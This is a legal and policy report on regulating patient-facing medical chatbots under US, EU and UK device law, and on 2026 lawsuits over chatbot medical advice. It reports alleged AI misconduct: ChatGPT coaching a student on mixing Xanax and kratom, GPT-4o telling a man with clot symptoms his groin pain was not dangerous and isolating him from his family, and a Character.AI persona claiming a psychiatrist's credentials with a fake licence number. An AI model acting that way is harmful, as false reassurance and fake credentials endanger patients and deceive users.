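The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from advertising and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances of its distribution. The agency can also consider whether the company knows people use the product for a purpose it never advertised. However, the maker of a device the FDA has already authorised does not become responsible for a new use merely because it knows health-care providers have adopted that use. This exception would not cover a chatbot that the FDA has never authorised and that patients use themselves.

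Makers of medical devices have duties that increase with the device's risk. Even for the lowest-risk devices, they generally have to register the device, control its quality and report injuries. Most medium-risk devices also need FDA clearance before sale, and the riskiest need full approval. The FDA applies these rules to each function of a product separately, so a chatbot could be a device when it interprets symptoms but not when it drafts a letter. The agency can also decide not to enforce the rules against a product it considers low-risk, a policy called enforcement discretion.

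### The exemption for clinicians' software

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list five kinds of software that the act excluded, including patient records and tools for healthy living that have nothing to do with disease. The exclusion closest to medical advice covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

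1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health-care professional's decisions or recommends options to that professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

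Advice to patients fails the third and fourth criteria, because both require a health-care professional. The exemption makes sense only if someone qualified can check the software's reasoning, as Watson for Oncology's users could when they rejected a treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concludes that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. This slightly oversimplifies the statute. Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption is a device only if it also meets the general definition, so its maker must intend it for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose.

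The FDA also regulates some software whose output doctors would not have time to check, such as programs that warn of a possible stroke or predict a heart attack within the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras explain that people tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, especially when they have to act quickly. This reasoning applies even more to someone at home with chest pain, who is under as much pressure as the doctor and knows less medicine. Yet that person can get an answer from a chatbot that the FDA has never examined.

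### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued new versions of its guidance on decision-support software and on general wellness products, such as fitness trackers, without inviting public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for changes of this size. The agency reissued the decision-support guidance on January 29. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind companies or the FDA.

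The 2022 version had treated a program as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list. In the main change for clinicians' software, the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules on such a program when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The agency also removed a statement that software calculating a patient's risk of a disease could not qualify for the exemption. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the old policy had pushed developers to "build dumber software".

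Software for patients got no similar relief. Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA announced no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers and did not mention AI in the guidance, although it had promoted the changes as helping AI. In drafts written before 2022, the FDA had proposed not regulating some consumer tools, but it dropped that idea from the final version and did not restore it in 2026.

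Under an older policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against simple symptom checkers, which turn a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a provider. A chatbot can do the same, but it also accepts laboratory reports and photographs, and its answers aren't limited to a fixed list of conditions. Covington considers it unclear where tolerated symptom checkers end and regulated advice to patients begins. The FDA planned to reissue the policy as a draft in 2026.

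The wellness guidance changed more. In July 2025 the FDA had warned the fitness-band maker WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was a medical device because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the new guidance, a wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood sugar without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product if its maker offers it only for wellness and meets several other conditions.

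Those conditions would be hard for a chatbot to meet. The product can suggest that a user see a health professional, but Foley's *Digital Health Policy* explains that the notification must not name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal or recommend treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger expect that telling people to see a doctor without saying why will confuse them. A chatbot user can ask why, and any useful reply would probably break the rules.

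Makary's stance on chatbots was much more relaxed than the guidance on patients' software. In a Fox Business interview reported by the news site MeriTalk, he said "we're not going to outrun that lion" about software "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google". He added that the FDA would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result, but would guard against major safety concerns.

What Makary said in an interview does not change the law, and he assumed an answer to the hard question of whether ChatGPT only provides information. ChatGPT provides information when someone asks what insulin is, but it also interprets a person's case when they describe their symptoms and ask what is wrong. Makary also no longer runs the FDA. By August 2026, Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner, and the agency was asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

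### A user who uploads blood results

Suppose a woman uploads a laboratory report to a chatbot. Her fasting blood sugar is 310 mg/dL, about three times the top of the normal range. She writes that she has been thirsty and losing weight for weeks, and asks what is wrong.

The report meets the first two criteria of the exemption, because the FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor would fail the first criterion, since the FDA regards repeated measurements as a pattern. A photograph of a mole would also fail it, because the photograph becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. The woman's request still fails the third and fourth criteria, because she is not a health-care professional. Even software made for nurses might not qualify in her case, since blood sugar that high can be an emergency.

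The FDA has other policies that exclude some software for patients. Whether they help the chatbot's maker depends on what the maker intends it to do with the report:

| Intended reply | Likely status under FDA policy |
|---|---|
| Displays the result and explains what blood sugar is | Not a device, because it stores or displays results and gives general background |
| Suggests questions for her to ask a doctor | Not a device, because it is patient education |
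| Identifies diabetes as the likely cause and advises care today | A device, because it interprets the result and assesses a particular patient |

The woman needs the third reply. If she has diabetic ketoacidosis, one of the illnesses in the Mount Sinai test, waiting a week for an appointment could kill her. To avoid device law, a company could train its chatbot to stop at the second reply, which would make the product less useful and possibly more dangerous. Regulators would have to guard against this if they began enforcing the current rules strictly.

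### The same answer from three products

The woman could get the third reply from products with very different legal status. If a company sells an app to diagnose illness from blood tests, its advertising establishes that intended use, which makes the app a device. A denial in small print would do little to change that.

ChatGPT Health is harder to classify. OpenAI suggested using it to understand test results but said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. The suggested use could mean learning what a test measures, which is education, or learning what the result indicates about one's own health, which is close to diagnosis.

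A plain chatbot with no health section and no health advertising has the best claim to be outside device law. The main evidence against its maker would be that the maker knows how people use it. OpenAI can hardly deny knowing, since it publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health care. Under the regulation, the FDA may consider known use but need not treat it as decisive. The difference between the second and third products is shrinking, since ChatGPT can now use connected health records in any conversation if the user agrees.

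Quincy Martin, a student fellow, and Alex Peile, a law student, argue in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device. The article was published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard. They point out that the FDA can look beyond a company's marketing to a product's design and actual use. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor. Martin and Peile treat OpenAI's failure to block such questions as a design choice, and conclude that diagnosis is part of the product's intended use regardless of the disclaimer.

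A disclaimer cannot settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. If it could, any company could escape regulation by adding one sentence. The argument that a chatbot is a medical device because it lacks safeguards against medical use is weaker, since failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. Search engines do not block questions about coughs either, and few people would call them medical devices.

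OpenAI's own account of how it built ChatGPT Health is better evidence of medical intent, because it describes doctors helping to tune how strongly the product urges people to see a clinician. A company that trains and tests a product to do something usually intends the product to do it. OpenAI could answer that it was making a general product safer for questions people would ask anyway. That answer deserves some weight, because treating every safety improvement as proof of medical intent would discourage companies from making such improvements.

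Martin and Peile also think the FDA should be required to act, but US courts would be unlikely to force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA's refusal to act against the use of drugs for executions, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

### The case for treating chatbot answers as information

The FDA does not regulate medical dictionaries, electronic textbooks or first-aid encyclopaedias, and a chatbot can give much the same information in plainer language. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and asked the FDA not to stretch the word "device" beyond its statutory definition. Unlike a textbook, however, a chatbot can read someone's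 blood test and tell them what they probably have. Because the FDA regulates by function, it could regulate that kind of assessment and leave general medical questions alone.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. A chatbot's output is text, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to control what people publish and read. The FDA already reviews software that produces only a written warning, such as a sepsis alert, so communicating in words does not exempt a product. But those programs have a narrow medical purpose. Restricting which symptoms a company's chatbot may discuss with the public would raise a much harder constitutional question than requiring the company to report injuries or stop making false claims about accuracy.

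Makary's remark about a single inaccurate result also reflects a practical objection, that nobody could approve every answer in advance because users can ask anything and the company may change the model next month. But regulators decide whether a blood test's error rates are acceptable by judging it on a sample of patients, and they could test a chatbot's triage advice in a similar way. This would be much harder for a chatbot. In the Macquarie study, the measured rate of missed emergencies depended heavily on the format of the test. A regulator would have to choose realistic conversations and repeat the test after major updates. Meanwhile, it could require a company to report injuries without approving any answers.

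The most persuasive argument against applying device rules to chatbots is that the rules could hurt people who have no doctor. If the rules were expensive to follow, a company might make its chatbot refuse questions about symptoms. These people would lose the most, because their realistic alternative may be a search engine or nothing, and a chatbot that is often right could help them even if it is less reliable than a clinic.

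They also have the most to lose from a wrong answer, because nobody else is likely to catch it. Martin and Peile add that someone short of money has a strong reason to believe a chatbot that tells them nothing is wrong. This supports checking the advice more carefully, but not rules that would take it away. Together, the objections make a strong case against requiring approval for everything a chatbot might tell someone about health, but a much weaker one against regulating a company that promotes its chatbot for interpreting people's own symptoms and test results.

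### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also depends on purpose, covering software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. The "intended purpose" is the use the manufacturer describes in the label, instructions, promotional material, sales statements and clinical evaluation. The definition does not include what the manufacturer knows about actual use, so the manufacturer of a general-purpose chatbot who makes no medical claims has a stronger case than in the United States that the chatbot is not a medical device. A disclaimer would still be of little use to a company that advertised its chatbot for diagnosing symptoms.

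A chatbot that qualified as a medical device would face stricter rules than most symptom checkers once did. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the lower of two middle categories. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health, and to Class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent body must assess the product or its maker's quality system before sale. Even an ordinary question like the one from the woman with high blood sugar could put a chatbot in Class III, because a wrong answer about ketoacidosis can be fatal.

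The EU's AI Act adds further requirements, but which chatbots have to meet them depends largely on device law. An AI system that is a medical device and needs an independent assessment also counts as high-risk under the act, so its maker has to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. A chatbot in neither category is not high-risk on medical grounds. Makers of general-purpose models have other duties, mainly to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to control large-scale risks, but they don't have to show that a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

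The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may change. In December 2025 it proposed a wider revision of device law, which would loosen Rule 11 and stop most of the act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

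### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002 that follow older EU law, while Northern Ireland applies the current EU rules. In a March 2023 blog post, the MHRA said a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer did not claim it could be used for a medical purpose. A model was likely to be a device if its developer had built or adapted it for medical purposes or directed it towards them.

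Under that test, device law would cover a diagnostic app but not a plain chatbot. A chatbot's health section would be harder to classify than in the EU, because connecting medical records and tuning the answers with doctors' help could count as directing a general model towards a medical purpose. OpenAI left both the UK and the EU out of ChatGPT Health's January launch, though either privacy law or device law could explain that.

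A chatbot classed as a medical device in Great Britain might still get little scrutiny. Its maker might be able to register it in the lowest-risk class and certify it without outside review, as makers of symptom checkers generally did. The government has planned since 2022 to move much of this software into higher-risk classes, where an outside body would have to assess it. A national commission has since reported on how Britain should regulate AI in health care.

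## Lawsuits over chatbot medical advice and who should pay for harm

No regulator checked ChatGPT's medical advice before OpenAI released it, so people who believe the advice injured them have gone to court. Several patients and families sued in 2026, as did ten states in cases that at least partly concern health. By early December, no court appeared to have decided whether a chatbot's maker must pay for harmful medical advice. The plaintiffs' accounts are unproven, and their lawyers chose which messages to quote from conversations that ran for months.

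### Patients and families

On May 12, 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise Nelson on drugs, but that a newer model began coaching him in 2024. They say it "actively recommended" mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, an herbal drug with opioid-like effects, on the day he overdosed. Nelson died on May 31, 2025, from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers.

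Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* reports that ChatGPT warned Nelson that mixing drugs like Xanax with sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. His family alleges that the chatbot also suggested specific doses and never told him to get urgent help. They want damages and a court order pausing OpenAI's health products. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It added that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

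Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued on July 21 over a pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the arteries of the lungs). His lawyers give his account in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*. In 2024, he began asking GPT-4o about long-running gut and pelvic problems that several doctors had largely dismissed. He alleges that it diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. When he reported dizzy spells, it suggested that his condition wouldn't count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more. Clots in both lungs nearly killed him on July 13, 2025, hours after GPT-4o told him that a tender groin was "not something dangerous". Winters says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

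Winters says ChatGPT's earlier answers were better. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, it told him when to seek care and advised him to consult a provider. He alleges that such advice became rarer as his conversations grew longer. If so, a test that sends a chatbot a single message, like the one at Mount Sinai, could not have detected the problem.

According to *AI in Health Care*, a review of the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Winters is seeking damages and asking the court to make the chatbot refuse to diagnose or recommend treatment, have GPT-4o destroyed or withdrawn, and pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to his specific claims.

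David Rosenthal, 39, of Washington state, filed a similar suit in October. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses, and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, before he was hospitalized with mental health problems (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

In February a San Francisco court coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI so that one judge can decide the legal questions they share, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters's case has joined them. The original 12 concern delusions, suicide and other psychological harm, so the rulings that matter most for medical advice may come from cases that don't involve medical advice.

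### The states

On May 1, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where users create AI characters and talk to them. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) describes a state investigator's chat with a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The state alleges that Emilie claimed to have attended medical school, offered to assess the investigator for depression, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The company answered that its characters are fictional and that every chat has prominent disclaimers. The state accuses the company of breaking the licensing law, so its case does not depend on an injured patient.

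On October 14 eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Dangerous medical advice is one of many alleged harms, and the suits focus more on children. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI's reply also dealt mainly with children. The company said it had built protections for them and wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry", according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

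The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, makes a narrower claim about health that may be easier to prove. It accuses OpenAI of running social media advertisements that promoted ChatGPT as a way to manage one's health care without disclosing that it can be wrong. A court can decide that by reading the advertisements, without having to determine what made anyone ill.

### What each claim requires

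| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Defective design, under strict liability | The design was defective and caused the injury, even if the maker was careful |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or could have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning, and a proper one would have prevented the injury |
| Negligence | The maker owed the user a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the injury |
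| Unlicensed practice of medicine | The maker practised medicine without a licence and, in a suit for damages, this caused the injury |
| Unfair competition, under California law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent and cost the plaintiff money or property |

A plaintiff in California can prove that a design is defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Winters argues that a safer design already existed, because OpenAI could end conversations automatically and did so for copyright requests. Ending the conversation seems a poor remedy in a medical emergency, where telling the user to call an ambulance is more useful.

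Under the unfair competition law, individuals can recover money they paid and ask for an order stopping the practice, but they can't get damages for an injury. Consumer protection laws are more useful to states, which generally don't have to show that a false claim injured a particular person. Arizona used its law this way to get refunds for Theranos's customers.

Winters's lawyers use the licensing laws to support a claim of negligence, arguing that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the plaintiff belongs to the group the statute protects. The defendant then has to prove that it took due care.

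The lack of a licence is weak evidence that medical advice was bad. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that treating a patient without a medical licence did not by itself make a chiropractor negligent, and that the patient had to prove the treatment was unskilful. New York later changed this rule by statute.

### Laws against AI posing as a clinician

California's newer statute, in effect since January 1, 2026, extends the state's restrictions on medical titles to AI. Developers may not imply, through words in a system's advertising or functions, that its advice comes from a licensed human professional. Nelson's parents and Winters both rely on this law.

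The law is of limited use to them because Winters fell ill and Nelson died in 2025, before it took effect, and courts don't usually apply a new statute to earlier conduct. It also concerns false credentials rather than bad advice. Winters's lawyers argue that GPT-4o's language and conduct presented it as the equivalent of a licensed service, but that is a much less direct claim to credentials than Emilie's fake licence number.

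Other states have passed related laws. Oregon bars AI from using nursing titles. Nevada prohibits AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care, and Illinois prohibits AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it. ArentFox Schiff also cites recent laws in Delaware and Tennessee. In Congress, a bill introduced in March 2026 would ban chatbots from implying that they hold a professional licence and would let people sue over violations. Apart from the Illinois law, which covers only therapy, these measures mostly regulate how a chatbot describes itself, so one that never claims a credential could comply and still give harmful advice, such as telling someone with a blood clot to stay in a recliner.

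### The learned intermediary rule

The maker of a prescription drug or device usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient. This is the learned intermediary rule, which most US states follow. It assumes the doctor understands the risks, knows the patient and decides what to pass on. If the maker warned the doctor adequately and the doctor prescribed badly, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

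IBM could have used a similar argument for Watson for Oncology, since cancer doctors decided whether to follow its advice. When a chatbot answers patients directly, there is no doctor to warn, so its maker would have to give any necessary warning to the user, in words that a frightened person with no medical training can act on.

Courts have made exceptions to the rule where the doctor has little part in the decision. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts required a maker of birth control pills to warn women directly, partly because women were heavily involved in choosing the pill and might see a doctor only once a year. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's supreme court held that a company couldn't rely on the rule after advertising a contraceptive implant directly to women. Both cases still involved a prescription, whereas many chatbot users haven't seen a doctor at all, so chatbot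 makers would have an even weaker argument for the rule.

Without a doctor, the patient also lacks the usual person to sue. A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice over a misdiagnosis, and the doctor's insurer will usually pay if the claim succeeds. Winters has no such claim over ChatGPT's advice. He is suing OpenAI, Altman, and unnamed employees and investors under legal theories that no court appears to have applied yet to a chatbot's medical advice.

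### Whether the output is a product

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the publisher of a mushroom guide by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools and other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot conveys ideas in text, as a book does, but it also works like a tool, processing one person's symptoms to produce an answer that nobody wrote or checked.

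The closest ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old user of Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before trial. Whether a chatbot counts as a product under liability law is still an open question, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a guide for companies.

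California's courts could take a different view. In 2023 a state judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but allowed a negligence claim against them. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases does the same, the plaintiffs could still win, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

OpenAI may defend itself with arguments it has made in other cases. It has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked the First Amendment, a defense that one victim's widow disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The argument that it could not have known would be much weaker in a medical case, because OpenAI knows that people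 ask ChatGPT about their health.

### Platform immunity and disclaimers

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, so a patient usually can't sue a forum over another user's bad advice. A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to immunity because its own system writes the answer. Character.AI could claim immunity for the line calling Emilie a doctor if a user wrote it, but Emilie's supposed licence number probably came from the company's model.

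The social media cases are the closest guide here too. In 2023, state and federal judges refused to dismiss the cases in full under Section 230. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, strongly disagreed with both rulings and doubted that they would survive an appeal.

OpenAI's simplest defence is that it told users not to rely on ChatGPT. GPT-4o carried a label saying it could make mistakes and users should check important information. Winters's lawyers call this inadequate. A general warning may carry little weight when the product contradicts it, for example by confidently telling someone that a symptom is harmless and advising them to stay at home. Users would also lose much of the benefit of asking a chatbot if they had to check every answer with a doctor. But the warning is relevant to what a reasonable person would have done, and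 a jury could reduce Winters's damages if it thought he had ignored it.

### Proving that the advice caused the harm

Plaintiffs in these cases have better records than Theranos's customers did, because they have the chatbot's exact words. They must still prove that the person would have acted differently without the advice. Nelson's parents will have to persuade a jury that he would not have taken the fatal combination without ChatGPT's advice. He had used drugs before, and alcohol contributed to his death. Winters needs to show that the advice kept him in the recliner or delayed his treatment. His family had urged him to get medical care, so OpenAI can argue that he rejected good advice. Winters says the chatbot had isolated him from his family.

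A civil plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above 50%. When a chatbot makes an existing illness more dangerous, and nothing else distinguishes one patient from another, the probability is:

chance that the advice caused a death = (risk with the advice − risk without it) ÷ risk with the advice

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people with blood clots to wait at home, and 50 of them would have died even with prompt care.

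| | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after the advice | 90 | 150 |
| Deaths due to the advice | 40 | 100 |
| Chance that it caused any one death | 44% | 67% |
| Families who could prove their case | None | 150 |

In the first column, the company pays nothing for 40 deaths. In the second, it could have to pay for all 150, including 50 that would have happened anyway. Some states avoid the first result in malpractice cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery, but courts would have to extend the idea to chatbots.

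A California law that took effect in 2026 bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm.

### How federal approval can block a lawsuit

If the FDA gave a chatbot premarket approval, the agency's strictest review, an injured user might lose the right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst while a doctor used it to open Charles Riegel's artery. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict under state law would amount to such a requirement, so Riegel's claims failed.

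Clearance, the lighter procedure, generally does not prevent lawsuits. To clear a device, the FDA mainly checks that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that clearance did not block ordinary claims of negligence and defective design. The Court noted that premarket approval took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device, compared with 20 for clearance. A third procedure, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A medical chatbot might well go through De Novo, whose effect on lawsuits is less settled.

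Anyone who proposes approving chatbots therefore has to decide whether users could still sue. If approval blocked lawsuits, users would lose a right to compensation in return for a check made in advance. That could be a good trade if the check were thorough, but injured users would have to pay for any harm it failed to prevent. Some lawsuits would still be possible, because *Riegel* allows suits based on a breach of the FDA's own requirements. For example, a company could still be sued if it changed its model without a required review.

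Congress doesn't have to offer companies this protection. Prescription drugs also need full FDA approval, yet in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a woman who had lost an arm after an injection keep the damages she had won over the drug's inadequate warning. The device statute expressly overrides state requirements, but the drug statute has no equivalent provision for prescription medicines. A law on medical chatbots could also leave out such a provision.

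### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive states that software, including AI systems, is a product, a question US courts are still debating. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

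The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove if a chatbot missed an emergency, since researchers have published many examples of this failure.

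The directive still excludes pure information. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot maker could make the same argument about medical advice. It should be less convincing for a program that assesses a particular person's symptoms, because the error comes from how the software works, but the EU's courts have not yet decided the question.

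### Four ways to pay for harm

| Remedy | What an injured user must show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A defect that caused the injury | The maker |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the liability rule requires | The maker's insurer |
| No-fault fund | An injury that the fund covers | All makers, through a levy |
| Protection for makers who meet a standard | That the maker did not meet it | The injured user, if the maker did |

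Strict liability gives makers a reason to reduce errors that they can find and patients can't. It could also lead them to build chatbots that send everyone with a headache to hospital or refuse medical questions, because a company pays for the emergencies its chatbot misses but collects nothing when it correctly reassures people.

Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available for compensation, though it does not create a right to it. Theranos had dissolved by the time its customers settled their class action, and Walgreens paid them. OpenAI could cover large claims, but a small company with a popular health app might go bankrupt after one. An insurer would also have reason to examine a chatbot's error rate before setting a price. Doctronic, a US company whose AI renews some prescriptions, already has malpractice insurance for the AI.

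Under a no-fault fund, patients would not have to prove a defect. The United States has had one for vaccines since 1988, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If an injury appears on an official list and starts within a set time after the vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A chatbot fund might cost little. If 1,000 claims succeeded each year, averaging $500,000, a levy spread over 300 million users would be about $1.70 per user per year, though nobody knows how many claims there would be. Eligibility would be a bigger problem, because a delayed diagnosis usually leaves the patient with the effects of the original illness, and no list could separate the harm caused by the chatbot from the harm caused by the disease. The levy would also do little to make chatbots safer unless it rose with each company's error rate.

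Shielding makers from lawsuits if they meet a standard would give them more certainty, but its value to patients would depend on the standard. A bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would shield developers from some suits if they published details of how their AI works. It covers AI that professionals such as doctors use on behalf of clients, so it follows the logic of the learned intermediary rule. A similar shield for advice given directly to patients would need a stricter condition, such as a maximum rate of missed emergencies, because patients can't use technical documents to judge an answer.

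It would be reasonable to combine strict liability for serious injuries with insurance that guarantees payment. The case for a compensation fund would be stronger if evidence showed that many users suffer harm they cannot prove individually.

### Lawsuits in place of prior approval

Lawsuits have advantages over approving products in advance. They don't delay a useful chatbot or require anyone to decide first whether it is a medical device. They are also based on what happened to real people, whereas a regulator would have to rely on tests whose results can change with the test format. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents that outside researchers never see, and companies may improve their products to avoid more claims. OpenAI says it has continued to strengthen how ChatGPT responds in sensitive and acute situations, though lawsuits are only one possible reason.

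Lawsuits are also slow. Nelson's parents sued almost a year after he died, over a model that is no longer available. If they settle, as the parties did in *Garcia*, the public may learn little about how often the product fails, and no court will have set a rule for other companies.

The cases that reach court are also unusual. Nelson and Winters had long relationships with the chatbot, and the alleged errors were flagrant. In a more typical failure, a chatbot might tell an asthma patient to see a doctor within 48 hours, and the patient gets worse overnight. That patient may never suspect the advice, and a lawyer may not take the case if the patient recovers after a few days in hospital. A company could therefore leave a common error uncorrected for years without facing a claim. Regulators could find the error by testing the chatbot, but they would need the authority to demand a correction.

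## Proposals and pilots of 2026 for approving patient-facing AI

Lawsuits can compensate patients after an injury, but an agency that wants to prevent injuries has to decide what to check and when. In January 2026, Utah began an experiment that let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. In August, the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. A British commission published its own recommendations in September.

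### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18 and took comments until October 19. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The ideas apply only to products that count as medical devices. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency has little experience with such devices.

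The FDA proposes to judge risk by both what the software does and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. For the first criterion, *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four steps: giving information, directing someone to act, taking action under a health professional's supervision, and acting on its own.

The difference between informing patients and directing them is a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA considers a reply more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that.

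The asthma patient in the Mount Sinai test shows where a triage chatbot might fall on the two axes:

| Possible reply | What the software does | Harm if the reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how a rescue inhaler works | Gives information | Usually limited |
| Tells the patient the attack sounds mild | Close to directing action | Could be fatal |
| Tells the patient to see a doctor within 48 hours | Directs action | Could be fatal |
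| Books an appointment for two days' time | Takes action | Could be fatal |

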